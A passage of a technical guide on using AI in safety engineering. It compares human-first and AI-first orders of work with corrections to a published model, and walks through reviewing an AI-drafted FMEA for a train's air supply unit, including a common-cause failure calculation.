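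According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can easily check "Switch A connects to the reservoir at the point marked on this drawing" by looking at the drawing. "Common-cause failure is unlikely because the design is mature" may reassure a reviewer even though it isn't easy to check.

**Accountability.** Skitka studied whether holding people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias, but none of the language-model trials described here varied accountability. A signature makes a RAMS reviewer accountable in law or contract, but it may do little to keep the reviewer attentive if nobody could discover an omission until years later.

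### How far the results carry over to safety engineering

None of these experiments tested safety engineers. The direction of the effects probably carries over, because people made similar errors in monitoring tasks, image reading and written diagnosis. We can't infer the size of the effects, because the researchers often had the machine give wrong answers in a third or more of the relevant cases, and participants usually had minutes per case. A RAMS reviewer has longer, can ask colleagues, and is seldom the only reader.

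Other differences between these trials and RAMS review make the problem worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and a claim that two failures are independent is much harder to verify than most of the answers in these trials. Trial participants also know that someone will score their answers, while nobody scores an engineer's review of the tenth FMEA of the month.

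One trial in ordinary medical practice was more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes which consultations had involved the chatbot, and did not do significantly better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. These results are evidence against wholesale copying of AI output, but they don't rule out omission errors, since a physician can overlook the same thing as the chatbot without copying its text.

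Software developers' work is closer to safety engineering than physicians' work is. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers work for an hour each, mostly on their own projects or open-source code. The researchers judged 48.8% of 2,013 actions to be biased, and bias was more likely in actions that involved a language model. The study had no control group, and deciding which actions were biased took considerable judgement. The developers later undid, redid or discarded 29.4% of the actions that involved a language model. They could do this partly because faulty code often fails when someone runs it, whereas an FMEA can't be run to reveal a missing row.

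## Choosing whether the human or the AI goes first

Projects that use AI for hazard analysis choose an order of work, often without discussing it. Usually the AI drafts and a human checks. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) calls this "AI-first" order the prevailing template, and treats it as an open question whether AI should instead search second or in parallel with people. The order affects what the finished analysis contains, because people who have seen an AI result tend to miss what it missed.

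### Four orders of work

In AI-first work, the AI system drafts the analysis and an engineer reviews it. For the air supply unit, the engineer opens an FMEA that already has rows for both pressure switches, and has to notice that the pipe they share has no row.

When the engineer and the AI system work separately, each analyses the unit without seeing the other's result, and a lead analyst merges the two lists. The merged list includes the shared pipe if either original list did.

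With clerical AI, engineers do all the analysis, and the AI only formats tables, fills in templates and cross-references clauses of standards. It has little chance to influence which hazards the engineers think of, but it doesn't identify any hazards itself.

In human-first work, the engineer completes an analysis and the AI system then checks it for gaps. *The Competence Shadow* cites a tool by Shentu and Trapp that works in roughly this way, suggesting further causes for a fault tree that an engineer is building.

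### Siddique's model

Umair Siddique's *The Competence Shadow* presents a mathematical model of these four orders. The model measures the quality of an analysis, $Q$, as the share of the system's real safety issues that the analysis identifies. The symbols and his values for them are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $q_h$ | Share of issues an engineer finds alone | 0.85 |
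| $q_{AI}$ | Share of issues the AI finds alone | 0.65 |
| $k$ | Number of engineers | 1 or 3 |
| $\alpha_{\text{frame}}$ | Share of possible failures the engineer can still think of after seeing the AI's way of dividing up the problem | 0.8 |
| $\beta$ | Share of effort left for searching after checking the draft | 0.3 |
| $\eta_{\text{disagree}}$ | Share of their own findings that engineers keep when the AI did not list them | 0.7 |
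| $\gamma$ | Share of the normal time that managers allow | 0.6 |
| $\rho$ | Degree to which engineers and AI miss the same things | 0.3 |
| $q_{\text{shared}}$ | Probability of a shared blind spot | 0.4 |
| $\varepsilon$ | Probability that clerical work strays into analysis | 0.03 |
| $\delta$ | Share of issues affected when it does | 0.5 |
| $\eta_{\text{accept}}$ | Share of the AI's correct suggestions that the engineer accepts | 0.7 |
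| $\rho_{\text{rev}}$ | Degree to which seeing the engineer's analysis narrows the AI's search | 0.3 |

For AI-first work, the formula is

$$Q = q_{AI} + (1-q_{AI})\left[1-(1-\alpha_{\text{frame}}\,\beta\,\eta_{\text{disagree}}\,\gamma\,q_h)^k\right].$$

The finished analysis contains everything the AI found, plus any issues it missed that the reviewers find. The four losses multiply to about 0.10, so a reviewer who would find 85% of issues alone finds only 8.6% of those the AI missed. If the AI finds 65% of all issues, the finished analysis with one reviewer contains 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086, or 68%, of them.

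For separate work, the formula subtracts the issues that everyone misses for a common reason and the issues that everyone happens to miss independently:

$$Q = 1-\rho\,q_{\text{shared}}-(1-\rho)(1-q_h)^k(1-q_{AI}).$$

With three engineers, this gives 88%.

With clerical AI, the only loss comes from mistakes about where clerical work ends. For example, a model asked to tidy an FMEA might merge two rows and drop one of the causes. The formula is

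$$Q = q_h(1-\varepsilon\delta),$$

which gives 84%. Siddique adds that this order saves 30% of the time spent on the clerical tasks.

For human-first work, the engineer's own findings are safe, and the AI adds some of the rest:

$$Q = q_h+(1-q_h)\,\eta_{\text{accept}}\,(1-\rho_{\text{rev}})\,q_{AI}.$$

This gives 90%, the best of the four.

Siddique concludes that the same AI tool can improve or degrade an analysis depending on whether the human or the AI goes first, and that starting with the AI probably makes most safety analyses worse at present. The qualitative point is plausible, but the four percentages don't support a ranking.

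### Errors and unequal comparisons

The paper gives a threshold for AI-first work, the share of issues an AI must find for the result to match an unaided engineer. Setting the AI-first formula equal to $q_h$ for one reviewer, and writing $a$ for the product of the four losses, gives

$$q_{AI} = \frac{q_h(1-a)}{1-a\,q_h} = \frac{0.85 \times 0.899}{0.914} \approx 0.84.$$

*The Competence Shadow* prints 0.74 as the minimum share of issues the AI must find. A team that relied on this printed figure could approve an AI that finds 75% of issues, but the formula predicts that the finished analysis would then catch 77%, eight points below an engineer working alone.

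Staffing also differs between the orders. The 68% for AI-first work is based on one reviewer, while the 88% for separate work is based on three engineers. With three reviewers, the AI-first figure rises to 73%. The AI contributes almost nothing to the 88%, because the formula would still give 87.8% for three engineers if the AI found no issues.

With one engineer, the formula for separate work gives 84%, less than the 85% the engineer finds alone. The formula must be wrong, because adding the AI's list can't remove issues from the engineer's. It subtracts the 12% of issues that everyone misses in addition to the engineer's own 15%, when the 12% should be part of the 15%. With that corrected, one engineer and the AI together find 87%. If instead the AI's misses are independent of the engineer's, they find 95%.

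This mistake also explains why human-first work appears to beat separate work. The human-first formula leaves out shared blind spots. Otherwise, it describes a merged list minus the items lost when the engineer rejects good suggestions or the AI follows the engineer's lead. With the same engineer and AI, human-first work therefore can't beat a merge that keeps every correct item.

Time matters even more. Siddique writes that schedule pressure also affects separate work and the engineer's first analysis in human-first work, but he includes $\gamma$ only in the AI-first formula. If the engineer in human-first work also gets 60% of the normal time and finds proportionally less, the result falls from 90% to 67%, slightly below AI-first work. This probably overstates the loss, since engineers tend to find the most in the first hours of an analysis. If they find the same fraction of what remains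 each hour, human-first work gives 78% and AI-first work 71%. A manager who switches to human-first work but keeps the shortened schedule could lose most of the benefit.

Siddique's model also leaves out false findings. Suppose a plant has 100 real issues and an AI draft contains 65 of them. In the HAZOP test of four AI models described earlier, the best rate of valid entries was 37%. At that rate, the draft would have about 176 entries, 111 of them wrong. At three minutes an entry, checking it would take almost nine hours, including five and a half on the wrong entries. Siddique's model would give this draft the same score as one with only the 65 correct entries.

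The comparison favours AI-first work in one respect, because the formula assumes that the reviewer keeps every correct item in the AI draft, while the engineer in human-first work rejects 30% of the AI's correct suggestions. Some difference is reasonable, because a row already in a table stays there unless someone deletes it. But if reviewers deleted a tenth of the AI's correct rows, the AI-first figure would fall to about 62%.

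### What measured values do to the result

Siddique states that he chose his values for illustration and calls for experiments to measure them in safety engineering. Nobody can measure $q_h$ directly on a real project, because there is no complete list of issues for comparison. Experiments in other fields can at least show which assumptions matter most.

The most important value is how much of their own ability reviewers keep after seeing an AI result. Siddique's values imply about 17% before any cut in time. In the mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues, readers with computer-aided detection kept about 61% of their ability to find unmarked but visible cancers (33% found, against 54% without it). If engineers also kept 61% and had no time cut, AI-first work would find 83% of issues, two points less than the unaided engineer, and the AI would need to find 69% of issues to break even. With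 the 40% time cut, AI-first work would find 76%. The 61% is only a rough guide for engineers, but it shows that Siddique's 17-point loss depends on his choice of values.

We also need to know how often people accept good suggestions after they have committed to an answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. Those eight changed their answers on only 5% of the findings where they and the AI disagreed. The AI was wrong in many of those disagreements, so the 5% does not directly measure $\eta_{\text{accept}}$, but it is far below 70%.

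*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. It combines ten datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time. Putting 34% into Siddique's formula lowers the human-first result from 90% to 87%. If engineers switched only 5% of the time, the AI would add less than half a percentage point to what the engineer finds alone.

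Reluctance to change an answer also helps when the AI is wrong. When the AI disagreed and was wrong, people kept their own answer 80% of the time. Fogliato and colleagues found a similar trade-off on the findings that radiologists agree on most. When the AI was wrong, those who answered first were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for those who saw the AI's output from the start. When the AI was right, those who answered first did slightly worse, at 94% compared with 96%. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%, and so was the average time, at about 190 seconds an image. The AI's flags also had less influence on findings that needed immediate care, which suggests that people think harder when more is at stake.

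Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding only if they differ. This beat giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The second person sided with a correct AI 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had to overrule themselves. But they rejected a wrong AI answer only 47% of the time, so the method did worse than AI advice when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

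Staffing was also unequal in that comparison, because people and AI disagreed in about a third of cases and each of those needed another person. The researchers simulated the method from existing answers instead of running it live. Even so, the result suggests that someone other than the author of an FMEA should judge the gaps an AI finds in it. Wrongly accepting a row usually wastes time, but wrongly rejecting one can leave out a hazard. The method doesn't help with a hazard that both the engineer and the AI missed, because they appear to agree.

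The evidence on $\rho_{\text{rev}}$, the narrowing of the AI's search, is better. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published medical cases, with and without a clinician's list of diagnoses. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, which is the situation a gap search is meant for, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than they did without the list. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o but 1.7 to 4.4 for GPT-5 at settings that made it reason for longer, and Gemini 3 Pro had no significant drop. Siddique's 30% therefore looks too pessimistic for strong reasoning models. Reducing it to 5% raises the human-first result by less than two points, so persuading engineers to accept good suggestions matters more.

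The same study gives another reason to run the AI on the drawings alone before showing it a human's analysis. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the clinicians' suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting repeated 11%. An AI told that the air supply unit's two switches are independent could repeat the claim in its own analysis, and the engineer could mistake this for confirmation.

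Few experiments have tested a full sequence of human and AI work. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors gave a diagnosis before and after seeing an AI system's answer. Accuracy rose from 78% to 86% among fellows, who are specialists in advanced training, and stayed about the same among residents (90% before, 89% after). Siddique's prediction of a five-point gain from human-first work falls between these two results. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar gains for physicians who diagnosed first and those who used AI throughout, although each group had only five or six people.

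The randomised trial by Everett and colleagues is the fairest test of Siddique's model so far. Clinicians alone scored 75% and the AI alone scored 87%. From these scores, Siddique's formulas predict 88% for AI-first work and 86% for human-first work. The trial measured 85% and 82%, so the model correctly predicted which order would score higher but overestimated both scores by a few points. However, Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points, not two or three. The trial also can't test Siddique's main warning, which is about an AI that is weaker than the people who use it.

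### When AI-first work wins

The table shows the share of issues that one engineer and one AI find together when review time is not reduced. It assumes that the engineer alone finds 85% of issues and that the engineer's misses are independent of the AI's.

| Order of work | AI finds 65% | AI finds 85% | AI finds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-first, with Siddique's losses | 70% | 87% | 96% |
| AI-first, with the loss from the mammogram study | 83% | 93% | 98% |
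| Separate work, every correct item kept | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| Clerical AI | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Human-first, with Siddique's losses | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Human-first, AI run separately, 34% of its correct suggestions accepted | 88% | 89% | 90% |

If we apply Siddique's losses to human-first work, AI-first work becomes the better option once the AI finds somewhere between 81% and 90% of issues. Above that range, the engineer's tendency to reject good suggestions does more harm than the AI's influence on the engineer. If the AI finds 95% of issues, human-first work does worse than the AI alone.

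Separate work is best in every column, but only because the table assumes a perfect merge. If the lead analyst accepts 71% of the AI's correct additions, separate work with the strongest AI finds 95% of issues, slightly less than AI-first work does.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) re-analyses a study of melanoma diagnosis in which clinicians with AI support did about eight points better than clinicians alone, but about two points worse than the AI alone. It contrasts this with a coding benchmark on which an AI agent alone solved under 1% of tasks, people alone 19%, and the two together 31%. An AI that fails at a whole task can therefore still help a person a great deal, which a single figure for $q_{AI}$ doesn't capture. A project should compare the engineer and AI together with each of them alone before deciding which goes first.

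No study has shown an AI finding 81% to 90% of the real hazards of a new plant, but models may already be that good at narrower tasks. The tool that Hammad and colleagues tested found every documented dependency in 15 software modules, and few engineers would match that by reading specifications when tired. For tasks like this, asking an engineer to go first mostly wastes the engineer's time.

Limited staff time can justify letting the AI go first even when it is weaker than the human analysts. Suppose a team has 240 hours for ten routine FMEAs of equal size. Each takes 40 hours to write by hand, so the team finishes six and finds 85% of the issues in them, or 51% of the issues across all ten. Each takes 24 hours with an AI draft, so the team finishes all ten and finds 68% of the issues, even on Siddique's pessimistic figures. This argument only works if the team would otherwise leave four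 FMEAs unwritten. If the project needs all ten for approval, writing them by hand would delay it instead.

Having the human go first also adds relatively more time in RAMS than in medicine, because a complete FMEA can take a week, whereas a diagnosis takes a few lines to write down. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians took 688 seconds a case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians who went first and followed the instructions took 723 seconds, 15% longer than when the AI went first. As a quicker compromise, the engineer can spend an hour or two listing the worst hazards and the likely common causes before opening the AI draft. Nobody has measured how much of the benefit this keeps.

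AI-first work can also go one step at a time. Qi and colleagues compared three ways of using ChatGPT for STPA. When ChatGPT did the whole analysis from one brief instruction, it missed some of the unsafe control actions that human experts had identified in published analyses of the same systems. When experts prompted it step by step, it found all of the published ones and some new ones. It found the most when the experts also examined each answer before asking the next question, but this took the most time and skill. The study used only two systems and a 2023 model, and the comparison with the published analyses is uneven because the experts put in extra effort. The results still suggest pausing a long AI draft for review at points where an error would spread, such as after the list of control actions.

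Finally, a project can use AI-first work by default and switch to a separate human analysis where the AI is likely to fail. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) models this choice using a warning that takes no extra work to obtain and is available before the person starts. If the warning identifies the AI's blind spots reliably enough, the person does best to work independently only on the flagged cases. A weak warning doesn't change the best choice. In RAMS, a new component, an undocumented interface or a poor drawing could serve as a warning, though nobody has tested how well these predict what an AI misses.

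The same model suggests that the best order can depend on what people have done before. In 23 of its 135 settings, whether AI-led or independent work ranked higher for the next case depended on which of the two the person had used for the previous 30. An engineer who has only reviewed AI drafts may therefore benefit less from going first than the other experiments imply, and a project team that wants to keep that option has to give its engineers regular practice.

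### A decision table

The order should depend on how well AI does the task, how severe the consequences of a missed issue could be, how new the design is, and how much staff time the project has. Severity matters because finding an extra issue is worth more when people could die. Novelty matters because AI has fewer relevant documents to draw on when a design is new, and engineers and AI are more likely to miss the same issues. When two rows of the table apply, the row with the more severe consequence should determine the order.

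The recommendations are judgements, since no experiment has compared the four orders on a real safety analysis. The case for AI-first work is strongest in the first two rows and will extend to others as models improve. For the air supply unit, the project could have AI extract the parts list and draft the routine FMEA rows, while an engineer who hasn't seen the draft looks for common causes. The AI and the engineer would then each have a chance to find the shared pipe.

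| Task | Severity of a missed issue | Novelty | Staff time | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting parts, signals and documented dependencies | Any | Any, if the documents are clear | Short | AI-first, with a check against the sources |
| Routine FMEA rows, or an update after a small change | Delay or minor damage | Familiar design | Short | AI-first |
| Routine FMEA rows | Injury | Familiar design | Moderate | AI-first, after the engineer has listed the worst hazards and common causes |
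| FMEA or fault tree | Injury or death | Partly new design | Moderate | Human-first, with the AI run on the drawings alone and a second engineer judging its additions |
| Identifying hazards by HAZOP or STPA | Death | New design | Ample | Separate work, with more than one engineer if possible |
| Identifying hazards by HAZOP or STPA | Death | New design | Short | Separate work on the most dangerous functions first, and more time for the rest |
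| Risk ratings and claims that failures are independent | Injury or death | Any | Any | Human-first, with the AI looking for contradictions |
| Formatting, acronyms and cross-references | Any | Any | Any | Clerical AI, with a check that no row or qualifier has changed |

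## Reviewing an AI-drafted failure analysis step by step

A reviewer of an AI-drafted FMEA has to check what the draft contains and find what it leaves out. The eight steps below start with work that doesn't involve the draft, because people search less well once they have seen a machine's result. Most of the steps come from guidance engineers wrote for checking one another's analyses, and nobody has tested the whole sequence on AI drafts.

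The fullest guidance is in *Guidance Notes on Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) for Classification* (2015) by ABS, a classification society that checks ships and offshore installations against safety rules. It lists typical problems in the FMEAs ABS receives and suggests using the list as a checksheet. The problems include leaving out parts, critical operations, and common-cause or hidden failures; descriptions too thin to follow; and off-the-shelf tables that don't match the latest design. AI drafts have faults similar to those in these human-written FMEAs.

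### Step 1: fix the design baseline

The reviewer first lists the documents that define the design, with their issue numbers. For the air supply unit, these are the piping drawing, the wiring diagram, the parts list, the controller specification and the maintenance and test procedures. ABS expects an FMEA to refer to the version of the design submitted for approval and warns that any later revision may change the findings.

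Suppose the project folder contains two issues of the piping drawing. Issue B gives each pressure switch its own sensing pipe. Issue C, the current one, connects both switches to a single pipe. The AI tool's source list gives only "piping drawing", so the reviewer can't tell which issue the tool used. The reviewer records issue C as the baseline and has to check every row that involves the pipe.

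### Step 2: write a short list of hazards before opening the draft

Next, the reviewer spends an hour or two with the drawings and writes down the worst things the unit could do and the likeliest ways for its protection to fail. A list for the air supply unit might read:

- the reservoir bursts
- the train loses air and stops in a tunnel
- the compressor starts while a technician is working on it
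- water in the air freezes in the brake pipes
- one cause disables both pressure switches

NASA set a much larger precedent after the Space Shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986. It had the contractor McDonnell Douglas analyse the orbiter's 28 subsystems without relying on the existing FMEAs, then compare its results with them. *Independent Orbiter Assessment FMEA/CIL Assessment Final Report* (Hinsdale, 1988) reports 1,693 disagreements about critical items. NASA accepted 304 of the contractor's recommendations, and the contractor withdrew the other 1,389.

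The most important finding was a previously unknown failure that could have killed the crew. An autopilot button could stick, leaving the crew unable to permanently disengage the autopilot, and the orbiter would try to land itself. It would miss the runway without a microwave landing system on the ground, and that system had been unavailable on four of the previous seven flights.

The independent analysis created a lot of unproductive work, since 82% of the disagreements led to no change. Hinsdale attributes many of them to ambiguous ground rules, such as what counts as redundant. A reviewer can avoid some of these disagreements by writing down, along with the hazards, what the project means by a failure, a redundant part and each severity rating.

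The exercise also showed that two lists of similar length can differ considerably. For the landing gear and brakes, *Independent Orbiter Assessment (IOA)* gives 259 failure modes from the contractor and 267 from NASA, with disagreement on 75. A reviewer should therefore compare an AI draft with the short list hazard by hazard, and not rely on the number of rows.

### Step 3: check coverage

The reviewer now opens the draft, which has 60 rows. Six of them read as follows.

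| Row | Part and failure | Cause | Effect | Detection | Severity / likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Motor does not start | Broken winding | Reservoir pressure falls; brakes come on and the train stops | Low-pressure warning in the cab | Medium / medium |
| 2 | Controller does not stop the motor at 10 bar | Welded output relay | Pressure rises to 11 bar; switches stop the compressor | Controller self-test | Low / low |
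| 3 | Switch A and its contactor do not cut the motor's power | Corrosion | No trip from A; B still stops the compressor | Annual test | Low / low |
| 4 | Sensing pipe to switch A is blocked | Dirt or ice | No trip from A; B still stops the compressor | Annual test | Low / low |
| 5 | Safety valve does not open | Valve sticks to its seat | No immediate effect; switches still protect the reservoir | Reservoir pressure gauge | High / low |
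| 6 | Both switches fail to stop the compressor | Random failure of A and B | Overpressure; safety valve opens | Annual test | High / very low (2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per demand) |

All six rows are specific and easy to read, but only the first is right as it stands.

To check coverage, the reviewer draws a grid with the parts down the side and the operating modes across the top, and marks each combination the draft addresses.

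| Part | Filling an empty reservoir | Normal running | One switch out of use | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor and compressor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Controller | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Switches and contactors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sensing pipe | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Safety valve | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Each "no" needs either a new row or a written reason why nothing can go wrong there. The gaps are in the two right-hand columns, so the draft probably assumes throughout that the unit is complete and working. For example, row 3 relies on switch B, so it is false when a depot has isolated B because of repeated false trips.

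A grid of parts can miss a function that no part performs, so the reviewer checks the draft again, function by function: supply air, stop at the right pressure, relieve excess pressure, and keep the compressor off while someone works on it. The drawings show nothing that performs the last function, and the draft has no row for it.

For each function, ABS suggests considering premature or spurious operation, failure to operate, intermittent operation, failure to stop, loss of output and degraded output. The 60 rows also omit spurious operation of the trip, which would leave the train short of air.

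The effects column should also cover effects beyond the unit. ABS gives the example of a ship laying pipe on the seabed. If the machine that holds the pipe under tension stops, the pipe anchors the ship, which could be dangerous in worsening weather. An FMEA limited to the machine would record only a loss of tension control.

### Step 4: check each row against a source

For each row, the reviewer opens the document that should support the cause, the effect, the detection and the ratings. After inspecting the evidence, the reviewer makes one of the five decisions that Gangopadhyay and colleagues give: accept, reject, edit, merge or split.

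| Row | What the sources show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The wiring diagram and the cab display specification support the effect and the warning | Accept |
| 2 | The self-test covers the processor and not the output relay. Fleet records show this failure about three times in a train's 30-year life, and the project's scale reserves "low" for less than once | Edit the detection and likelihood |
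| 3 | A corroded switch and a welded contactor have different causes and need different maintenance | Split into two rows |
| 4 | In issue C, both switches use one pipe, so a blockage disables both | Merge with the row for switch B's pipe; correct the effect and the severity |
| 5 | A gauge can't show whether a valve would open; only a lift test can | Edit the detection |
| 6 | The probability assumes that nothing can disable both switches at once | Reject |

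Row 4 is the most dangerous. It describes the right failure and a design that existed in issue B. It also fills the "sensing pipe" cells in the coverage grid, so a reviewer who checked only coverage would conclude that the draft had dealt with the pipe.

Detection entries need particularly careful review because the models that Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy tested were weak at detection, and ABS lists overlooking hidden failures in existing controls as a common problem in human work. For each row, the reviewer can imagine that the part failed this morning and work out who would notice, and when. If the safety valve in row 5 had stuck, for example, nobody would notice until a lift test or an overpressure.

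Ratings need a source too, such as failure records or the project's own severity scale. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) names inconsistent estimates of severity, occurrence and detection as a main limitation of language models in FMEA. Gangopadhyay and colleagues advise against accepting a rating just because it looks plausible. If the reviewer can't find a source, they should mark the rating as a judgement and record who made it.

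The obvious document to check sometimes doesn't show how one cause could make two parts fail. *Space Vehicle Failure Modes, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA) Guide* (Duphily, 2009) describes a circuit board with two redundant conductors. A resistor mounted above both of them overheated and burnt out both. The schematic didn't show this hazard, but anyone looking at the board could have seen it. For the air supply unit, the wiring diagram might likewise show two separate contactors without showing that they sit side by side in a hot, unventilated box.

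### Step 5: recompute the numbers

The text accompanying row 6 reads: "The overpressure trip uses two redundant pressure switches, each with its own contactor. With a dangerous failure rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and annual testing, the average probability of failure on demand is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, within the range for SIL 4." This failure rate is half that in the earlier example of this unit.

To check the result, the reviewer derives it. Each switch, with its contactor, fails unnoticed at a rate $\lambda$. At a time $t$ after the last test, the probability that it has failed is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, which is very close to $\lambda t$ when $\lambda t$ is small. If the two switches fail independently, the probability that both have failed is $(\lambda t)^2$. The trip could be needed at any moment between tests, so the reviewer averages over the test interval $T$:

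$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (\lambda t)^2\,dt = \frac{(\lambda T)^2}{3}.$$

With $T$ = 8,760 hours, $\lambda T$ is 0.00876 and the answer is 2.56 × 10⁻⁵. Lundteigen and Rausand get the same figure from the same inputs in their teaching slides, *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. A common shortcut is to average each switch's failure probability first, which gives $\lambda T/2$, and then square it. The result, 1.9 × 10⁻⁵, is 25% too low because a technician tests both switches on the same day, so both are most likely to be in a failed state late in the same year.

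The draft's arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who stops here will tick the row. The error is in the assumption of independence. Suppose that a fraction $\beta$ of each switch's dangerous failures has a cause that disables both. Independent failures then occur at the rate $(1-\beta)\lambda$, and common-cause failures at the rate $\beta\lambda$. Lundteigen and Rausand treat the common cause as one extra component in series with the pair, so its failure alone is enough to defeat the trip. Its average probability of having failed is

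$$\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \beta\lambda t\,dt = \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}.$$

Adding the independent failures gives the formula used in the earlier example of this unit:

$$\frac{((1-\beta)\lambda T)^2}{3}+\frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}.$$

exida, a functional safety company, gives a formula of the same form for two channels of which one is enough. With $\beta$ = 5%, the first term is 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 2.19 × 10⁻⁴, for a total of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. That is about nine times the figure in the draft, and the common cause accounts for 90% of it.

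For safety functions needed less than once a year, the general standard IEC 61508 defines SILs by the average probability of failure on demand. SIL 4 covers 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, and SIL 3 covers 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The trip therefore drops from the SIL 4 band to the SIL 3 band. The railway bands given earlier are rates per hour, so the IEC 61508 bands serve only as a comparison here and can't be used to assign the trip a SIL. Any common-cause share above about 1.7% takes the trip out of the SIL 4 band, so the conclusion hardly depends on the 5%.

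The arithmetic in the draft's two sentences is correct, but it assumes that the switches fail independently without saying so. A reader can easily take "redundant" to mean that nothing disables both switches, when it means only that there are two. "Each with its own contactor" draws attention to the separate parts and away from the shared pipe. The formula has no $\beta$ in it, so the reviewer has no suspicious value to query. Wherever a calculation multiplies failure probabilities, the reviewer should write the assumption out in full, here "no single cause can disable both switches", and look for evidence against it.

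The 5% share looks optimistic. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) draws on a review of some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests a share of 15% for instruments that measure pressure, level, temperature and flow, compared with 6% in a 2013 data handbook. For the other equipment studied, it suggests 11% to 20%, compared with 5% to 7%. However, the results varied a lot between installations, and trains are a different environment. At 15%, the trip's failure probability is 6.8 × 10⁻⁴, or 26 times the draft's figure.

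The test interval may also be wrong. The annual test misses a blocked pipe if the technician applies the pressure at the switches. If all the common-cause failures are blockages that are cleared only at an overhaul every eight years, $T$ in the second term becomes 70,080 hours. Even with $\beta$ at 5%, the result is then 1.8 × 10⁻³, two bands worse than the draft's figure.

Once the reviewer has found the pipe, it is better to give the pipe its own failure rate and test interval and keep $\beta$ for the remaining shared causes. Otherwise the calculation may count the pipe twice. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) provides formulas and a spreadsheet that allow for common causes, incomplete tests and staggered tests, so the reviewer needn't rely on the tool that wrote the draft.

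Human sources need the same checks. Elsewhere in their slides, Lundteigen and Rausand give the probability that a component survives a year as 9.83 × 10⁻², but the correct value is 0.983. Their next result, one failure in about 56 years, is right, so a reader is unlikely to notice the error without repeating the calculation.

### Step 6: search separately for omissions

The reviewer now puts the draft aside and searches the design again, partly because even a perfect FMEA would leave gaps. FMEA misses combinations of failures, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* warns that the method doesn't apply easily to procedures. The ministry also points out that most accidents have a significant human or external contribution, which FMEA doesn't usually treat as a failure mode. What the reviewer finds may belong in the hazard log or the fault tree instead of the FMEA.

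Interfaces are a good place to start, and Duphily recommends analysing them separately. The example is a motor that unfolds a spacecraft's solar panels and has two windings, each with its own electronic drive. In the table organised by function, a drive that delivers too little power causes only a loss of redundancy. In the interface table, a transistor in the same drive sticks on and keeps the current flowing. The winding heats up and could destroy the other one, so this failure gets the worst severity rating, loss of the mission. For the air supply unit, the reviewer would similarly trace each wire and pipe across the boundary. If the controller and both contactors share a power supply, for example, the reviewer needs to know what each of them does when the voltage sags.

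To check for maintenance and human error, the reviewer reads the procedures line by line and considers what happens if a technician skips a step, does it twice or does it on the wrong part. If the technician sets both switches with the same faulty gauge, both might trip at 13 bar instead of 11. Both would also pass an annual test done with that gauge. Neither the reviewer's short list nor the draft included this failure. Duphily also advises checking whether test equipment, or improper use of it, could damage the system without anyone noticing.

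Degraded operation covers everything the railway does with a partly broken unit, such as running with one switch isolated, towing a train that has no power, or feeding two trains from one compressor. Operating staff know which of these happen, and the drawings usually don't show them.

Common causes need a separate search. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish causes that affect both parts at once, such as a power surge, from causes that wear them down over time, such as vibration or damp. They also discuss cascading failures, in which one failure leads to the next. Hauge and colleagues provide checklists grouped by design, environment, and operation and maintenance. The two switches share a manufacturer, a pipe, a climate, a technician, a gauge and perhaps a production batch. The analysis needs a row for each of these or a reason for leaving it out.

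A second AI system can suggest extra candidates, but a person should still do this search. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI judges of clinical notes tend to overlook omissions. The tests used notes that still read naturally after a fact had been removed, and an FMEA without a row for the gauge reads just as naturally.

One reviewer is seldom enough. NASA advises having the designers of both the hardware and the software review software failure analyses, because no one person understands every component and a different point of view helps uncover hidden assumptions. For the air supply unit, a reviewer may learn more from half an hour with the technician who does the annual test than from another day with the drawings.

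### Step 7: record disagreements

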